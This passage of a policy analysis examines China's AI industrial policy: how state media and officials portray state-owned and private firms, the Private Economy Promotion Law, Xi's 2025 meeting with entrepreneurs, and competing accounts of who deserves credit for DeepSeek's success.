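Paul Triolo notes in the same forum that major Chinese banks had also begun to lend more to technology firms, and that some aimed to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30 percent. He expects more AI, chip and robotics firms to raise money on the stock market too. Firms still build the technology under both kinds of funding, but government priorities may influence a bank's lending targets as much as expected profits do.

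Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics compares the five-year plan with the US government's AI Action Plan. He counts 52 mentions of AI in the Chinese plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. He finds the Chinese and US plans strikingly similar, as both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and spread, and favour open-source models.

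The largest difference Chorzempa finds is in the role of the state. The US plan focuses on removing barriers through deregulation, while China's planners want the state to foster the inputs to AI, including chips, a national computing network and a market for data, so that China does not depend on the United States for them. The plans differ most on these inputs and less on the models themselves. Chorzempa notes that nothing in the Chinese plan prevents a company such as Alibaba from keeping its models closed, which leaves one of the most important commercial decisions in AI to the firm.

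## How do officials and state media portray state-owned and private firms?

National plans mostly refer to "enterprises" without distinguishing state-owned from private ones. Officials and journalists do distinguish them in speeches, news conferences and articles. They describe central state-owned enterprises as builders and organisers with national duties, and private firms as inventive businesses that deserve fair treatment and should be patriotic.

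### Central SOEs as builders and organisers

SASAC has its own campaign, the "AI+" special action, to get central SOEs to use and supply more AI. *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (Zhong, 2026) reports that on 28 January 2026 SASAC's vice-chairman, Pang Xiaogang, presented these companies as drivers of AI applications and, in the article's wording, "key organizers of a more coherent industrial layout". On 10 February its chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, repeated both roles and also described the companies as key providers of computing infrastructure. He told them to "raise their political stance", which in Party language means treating a task as a political duty, according to *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (Ren, 2026).

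Any large firm could provide computing power or promote AI. Organising an industry's layout is a bigger role, because it involves working out which parts to build and who should build them. But SASAC does not supervise private companies, so its SOEs would have to organise them by buying from them, sharing facilities or inviting them into joint projects.

Most of the achievements SASAC claims for the campaign are uses of AI in traditional industries. In August 2025 it published 40 "strategic and high-value" application scenarios, meaning specific jobs AI can do in a business. Economic Daily's *From “Bonsai-Style” Pilots to “Rainforest-Scale” Applications* (2025) describes several. The train maker CRRC built a model that simulates airflow around high-speed trains, and the oil company Sinopec built a platform for designing a material that purifies helium. China Railway Construction Corporation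 has used AI in tunnelling on more than 20 projects. By January 2026 SASAC claimed more than 1,000 scenarios.

These claims are hard to assess because they come from the body responsible for the companies, and neither newspaper explains what counts as a scenario. Some of the figures are also puzzling. Economic Daily reports that CRRC's model cut a simulation from days to ten seconds and improved "overall efficiency" by more than 30 times. Cutting even one day to ten seconds would make the simulation more than 8,000 times faster, so "efficiency" presumably refers to some longer process. *Central SOEs make strides in AI, quantum tech* (Ren, 2026) reports Zhang's statement in March 2026 that the AI computing capacity built by central SOEs had grown 17 times in two years, but it gives no starting point.

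China Daily's January article on AI reports that central SOEs invested 1.1 trillion yuan in research and development in 2025. This figure covers all their research, and China Daily does not report how much of the money went to AI. Zhang put their spending on basic research at 102.4 billion yuan, or 9.4 percent of the total, which also implies a total of about 1.1 trillion.

Officials and state media portray private firms mainly as participants. In February 2026, central SOEs formed a consortium for embodied intelligence, meaning AI for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The headline of Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026) mentions only the SOEs. Xinhua reports in the article that private companies, universities and research institutes also belong to the consortium, which SASAC guides. It does not name the private members or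 explain who makes the decisions.

Xinhua names three technology firms that have joined SASAC's open-source platform, the Huanxin Community: Huawei, the chip designer Moore Threads and the robot maker Unitree. Huanxin offers free use of 2,200 Chinese-made computing cards and has gathered more than 4,700 AI models. The cards may help small developers, but they are not much computing power for a national platform. A year earlier, Xinhua (2025) quoted a figure of 2,048 processors for training a single DeepSeek model.

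### Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs

Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing on 17 February 2025, four weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, counts 31 guests, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Six people spoke. Five ran companies in "hard tech" fields such as chips, robotics and electric vehicles, and the sixth was from New Hope, an agricultural company.

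The readout names the six speakers but not Liang or Ma, and it does not mention AI. RIETI treats Liang's presence as evidence that the government had put AI at the core of its national strategy. An invitation is weak evidence for that, since dairy and pig-farming companies also attended. The choice of speakers is better evidence, because Unitree's young founder spoke alongside the heads of Huawei and BYD.

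Xi promised private firms equal access to resources, fair competition and equal legal protection. He also repeated an old Party formula, the "two unwaverings", which commits the Party to unwaveringly "consolidate and develop" the public sector and unwaveringly "encourage, support and guide" the private one. The formula calls for guiding only the private sector, despite Xi's promise of equal treatment. Its word for "guide", *yindao*, is also used in the AI plans.

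Sinocism's *Xi Jinping emphasized at the private enterprise symposium* (2025) gives the full Chinese readout, which is much longer than Xinhua's same-day English report, *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025).

| What Xi said | Chinese readout | English report, 17 February |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on the private sector cannot and will not change | Yes | No |
| Firms should have equal access to resources and legal protection | Yes | Yes |
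| Officials must deal with unpaid bills and arbitrary fines and seizures | Yes | No |
| No firm can escape punishment for breaking the law | Yes | No |
| A firm's own drive to develop comes first | Yes | No |
| Entrepreneurs should be patriotic | Yes | Yes |

The English report therefore leaves out private owners' specific grievances and Xi's warning to them. As with the AI readouts, the omitted details were probably meant to instruct Chinese officials. The omissions do not seem intended to hide bad news from foreigners, because they include the most reassuring line in the speech, which Xinhua restored in an English version dated 20 February. A few days later, People's Daily Online's *Booming private sector, testament to China's economic potential* (2025) told foreign readers that the meeting had boosted global investors' confidence.

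Private owners had reason to want reassurance. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe a crackdown between 2020 and 2022, when the authorities halted the share offering of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. They argue that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and turn to technology for growth when they feel weak. In early 2025 the leaders had reason to do both, because DeepSeek had raised their confidence while the economy remained sluggish. If Singer and Sheehan are right, Xi's warmth towards private firms may depend partly on how much the economy needs them.

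### What the law promises private firms

On 30 April 2025, China's legislature passed the Private Economy Promotion Law, which the State Council had submitted. The law refers to "intelligent" technologies but does not mention AI by name. Under Article 28, the state supports private firms in joining national research projects, supports "capable" ones in leading major national technology tasks, and opens major national research facilities to private firms.

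At a State Council press conference on 8 May, the vice-minister of justice, Wang Zhenjiang, said that the Party's Central Committee had set out a new role for private firms in innovation at a meeting held while officials were drafting the law, and that the drafters added these provisions to match. Private firms' place in national projects thus began as a Party decision, which the legislature then turned into law. The 15th Five-Year Plan later repeated the promise to "capable" private firms.

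The "support" in Article 28 is not a right, and the law does not define "capable" or reserve any share of projects for private firms. Its penalties cover officials who exclude private firms from tenders, seize property unlawfully or fail to pay what they owe, but none applies specifically to Article 28. NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy* (2025) criticizes the law more broadly for lacking concrete measures to hold the government to its obligations.

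Zheng Bei, vice-chair of the NDRC, said at the press conference that private firms had won more than 80 percent of contracts worth under 100 million yuan, and that private capital had reached 20 percent of some nuclear power projects. She promised strong support for private firms in leading national technology tasks but did not say how many they were already leading. That number would be a better test of Article 28 than the contract figures.

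Under the law, private firms should also uphold the Party's leadership, and the state is to guide their research according to national strategic needs, industry trends and the scientific frontier. The law keeps the formula that public ownership is the mainstay, or main body (*zhuti*), of the economy and calls the private sector an "important component", so a private firm can be part of the main body of innovation but not of the economy. Brookings' *Will China's private economy promotion law reassure its private sector?* (2025), an essay on the draft law, traces the distinction between public ownership and the private sector through decades of constitutional amendments.

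Article 8 calls for more publicity for the innovations of private firms and their owners. On 10 May, before the law took effect, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2025) was already calling many private firms in AI, new energy and drones "trailblazers". It attributed their strength to market sensitivity and a lower cost of trial and error, but said they were short of funding, talent and access to research facilities.

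### Who gets the credit for DeepSeek?

State media gave several explanations for DeepSeek's success. An English-language Xinhua article on 31 January 2025 credited the company itself, describing its training methods, low costs and open-source models. It quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, on his refusal to make the models closed-source. Much of the praise in the article came from American technologists and investors, and the article did not mention government support.

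The overseas edition of People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, gave a similar account in Chinese. Its article, which appeared on Huanqiu as *锚定AI普惠“新坐标”* (2025), credited DeepSeek's algorithms, its open-source approach and Liang's habit of hiring new graduates of top Chinese universities. It also included his complaint that many Chinese chips fail to develop because they lack a supporting technical community. Public bodies appeared mostly as customers. For example, a district government in Shenzhen had installed R1, and the three big state-owned telecommunications operators had adopted DeepSeek's models.

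Other writers gave policy a share of the credit. In *Catalyst DeepSeek*, written for the state broadcaster CGTN, Yang (2025) said that policies "play a pivotal role" in creating the conditions for innovation, but that "greatness cannot be directly planned". Yang credited both policy and the market for the success of DeepSeek and other companies from Hangzhou, its home city. Yao (2025), in *How China Propels Global AI Innovation*, cited company innovation and an "ecosystem" of policy support, infrastructure, data and links between industry and universities.

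The most state-centred account came from China's ambassador to Nepal. In *How DeepSeek succeeded*, Chen (2025) told readers in Nepal that DeepSeek had benefited from China's "institutional strengths", including the 2017 AI plan and state computing projects. He then placed DeepSeek in a line of achievements beginning with "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the nuclear weapons and satellite programme run under the old whole-nation system. The comparison is misleading because Chen does not identify any task or money that the state gave DeepSeek.

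Several articles presented DeepSeek's success as a national achievement. *DeepSeek reaffirms China's continuous rise* (Gosset, 2025), published in China Daily, called it a "powerful statement" about China's strength in innovation and pointed to years of investment in education. *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor* (Zhou, 2025) called China's rise "unstoppable" but also quoted Liang on hiring people for their passion and curiosity. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can hire well and still depend on public universities for its recruits.

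State media also connected DeepSeek's success to Xi. Colville reports in *_China_Chatbot_15*, a China Media Project newsletter, that the state broadcaster CCTV gave Xi "all the credit" for China's AI momentum after DeepSeek. On 25 February, CCTV revisited his 2018 remarks about AI leading a new technological revolution. The next day, a People's Daily column said it was "no accident" that DeepSeek came from China, crediting the country's inclusive approach to development.

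Singer and Sheehan's account makes it unlikely that the leadership planned this success. They describe China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by DeepSeek, and say that invitations to high-level Party meetings came afterwards. But a government can help an industry without knowing which company will succeed, and Singer and Sheehan also describe state investment funds that steered money towards AI and a domestic market closed to major Western competitors. Scanlon, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, likewise attributes DeepSeek's success partly to a decade of government support combined with private incentives. Yang's version fits this evidence better than Chen's because Yang gives policy a role without describing DeepSeek as a state project.

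These articles varied in whom they credited, both for foreign and for domestic audiences. Xinhua credited the company in English and People's Daily did so in Chinese, while an ambassador abroad and a broadcaster at home gave the most credit to the state or its leader. DeepSeek's launch was also promoted to both audiences. According to Reuters' *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout*, the analysis firm Graphika found that accounts belonging to diplomats, embassies and state media amplified coverage of the launch on X and Facebook as well as the Chinese platforms Weibo and Toutiao. These accounts promoted the idea that DeepSeek challenged American dominance.

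### Company results and national results

State media can also shift credit from a company to the country without making a false claim. In January 2025 Xinhua presented open-source release as Liang's own choice. Three weeks later, in another article on DeepSeek, Xinhua (2025) called R1's open-source release "consistent with" the government's Global AI Governance Initiative. The phrase does not imply that the government asked for the release, but a hurried reader might think that DeepSeek was carrying out official policy. The same article said DeepSeek's breakthrough demonstrated "Chinese firms' innovation strength", which credits both the companies and the country.

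The government's March 2026 work report goes further in leaving companies out. It says "China-made large AI models" had "spearheaded" the growth of the global open-source ecosystem, in a passage Martin Chorzempa quotes in DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan. This wording identifies the models' country but not their developers. Similarly, People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) begins an article on the "DeepSeek Moment" by listing AI with aerospace, quantum communications and hypersonic systems as fields in which China has made breakthroughs.

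This wording may not be meant to hide the role of private companies. A work report is the government's annual account of the whole country, so naming the maker of every successful product would be odd. "China-made" also refers to where the models come from and doesn't imply that the state made them. And the party-state does not generally hide private companies' names, since Xinhua praised DeepSeek at length and the readout of Xi's meeting named six firms.

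Official reporting may favour SOEs in one respect. SASAC publicises its companies' work, so newspapers credit CRRC for its simulation model. Private AI developers have no equivalent supervisor promoting them as a group, and government reports can include their results in a national total without naming them.

Ren's February 2026 article on central SOEs describes "significant results" from SASAC's campaign, then gives national figures: more than 6,000 AI companies, 60 percent of the world's AI patents and over 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-source models. Readers could easily credit the SOEs with the downloads, although DeepSeek's models, among the best-known Chinese open-source models, came from a private start-up.

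However, Ren does not make that claim, and the article later covers consumer electronics and quotes a Tsinghua University professor on the AI industry as a whole. The figures are probably just background. The article does not give download figures by developer, so readers cannot tell how many downloads were of central SOEs' models.
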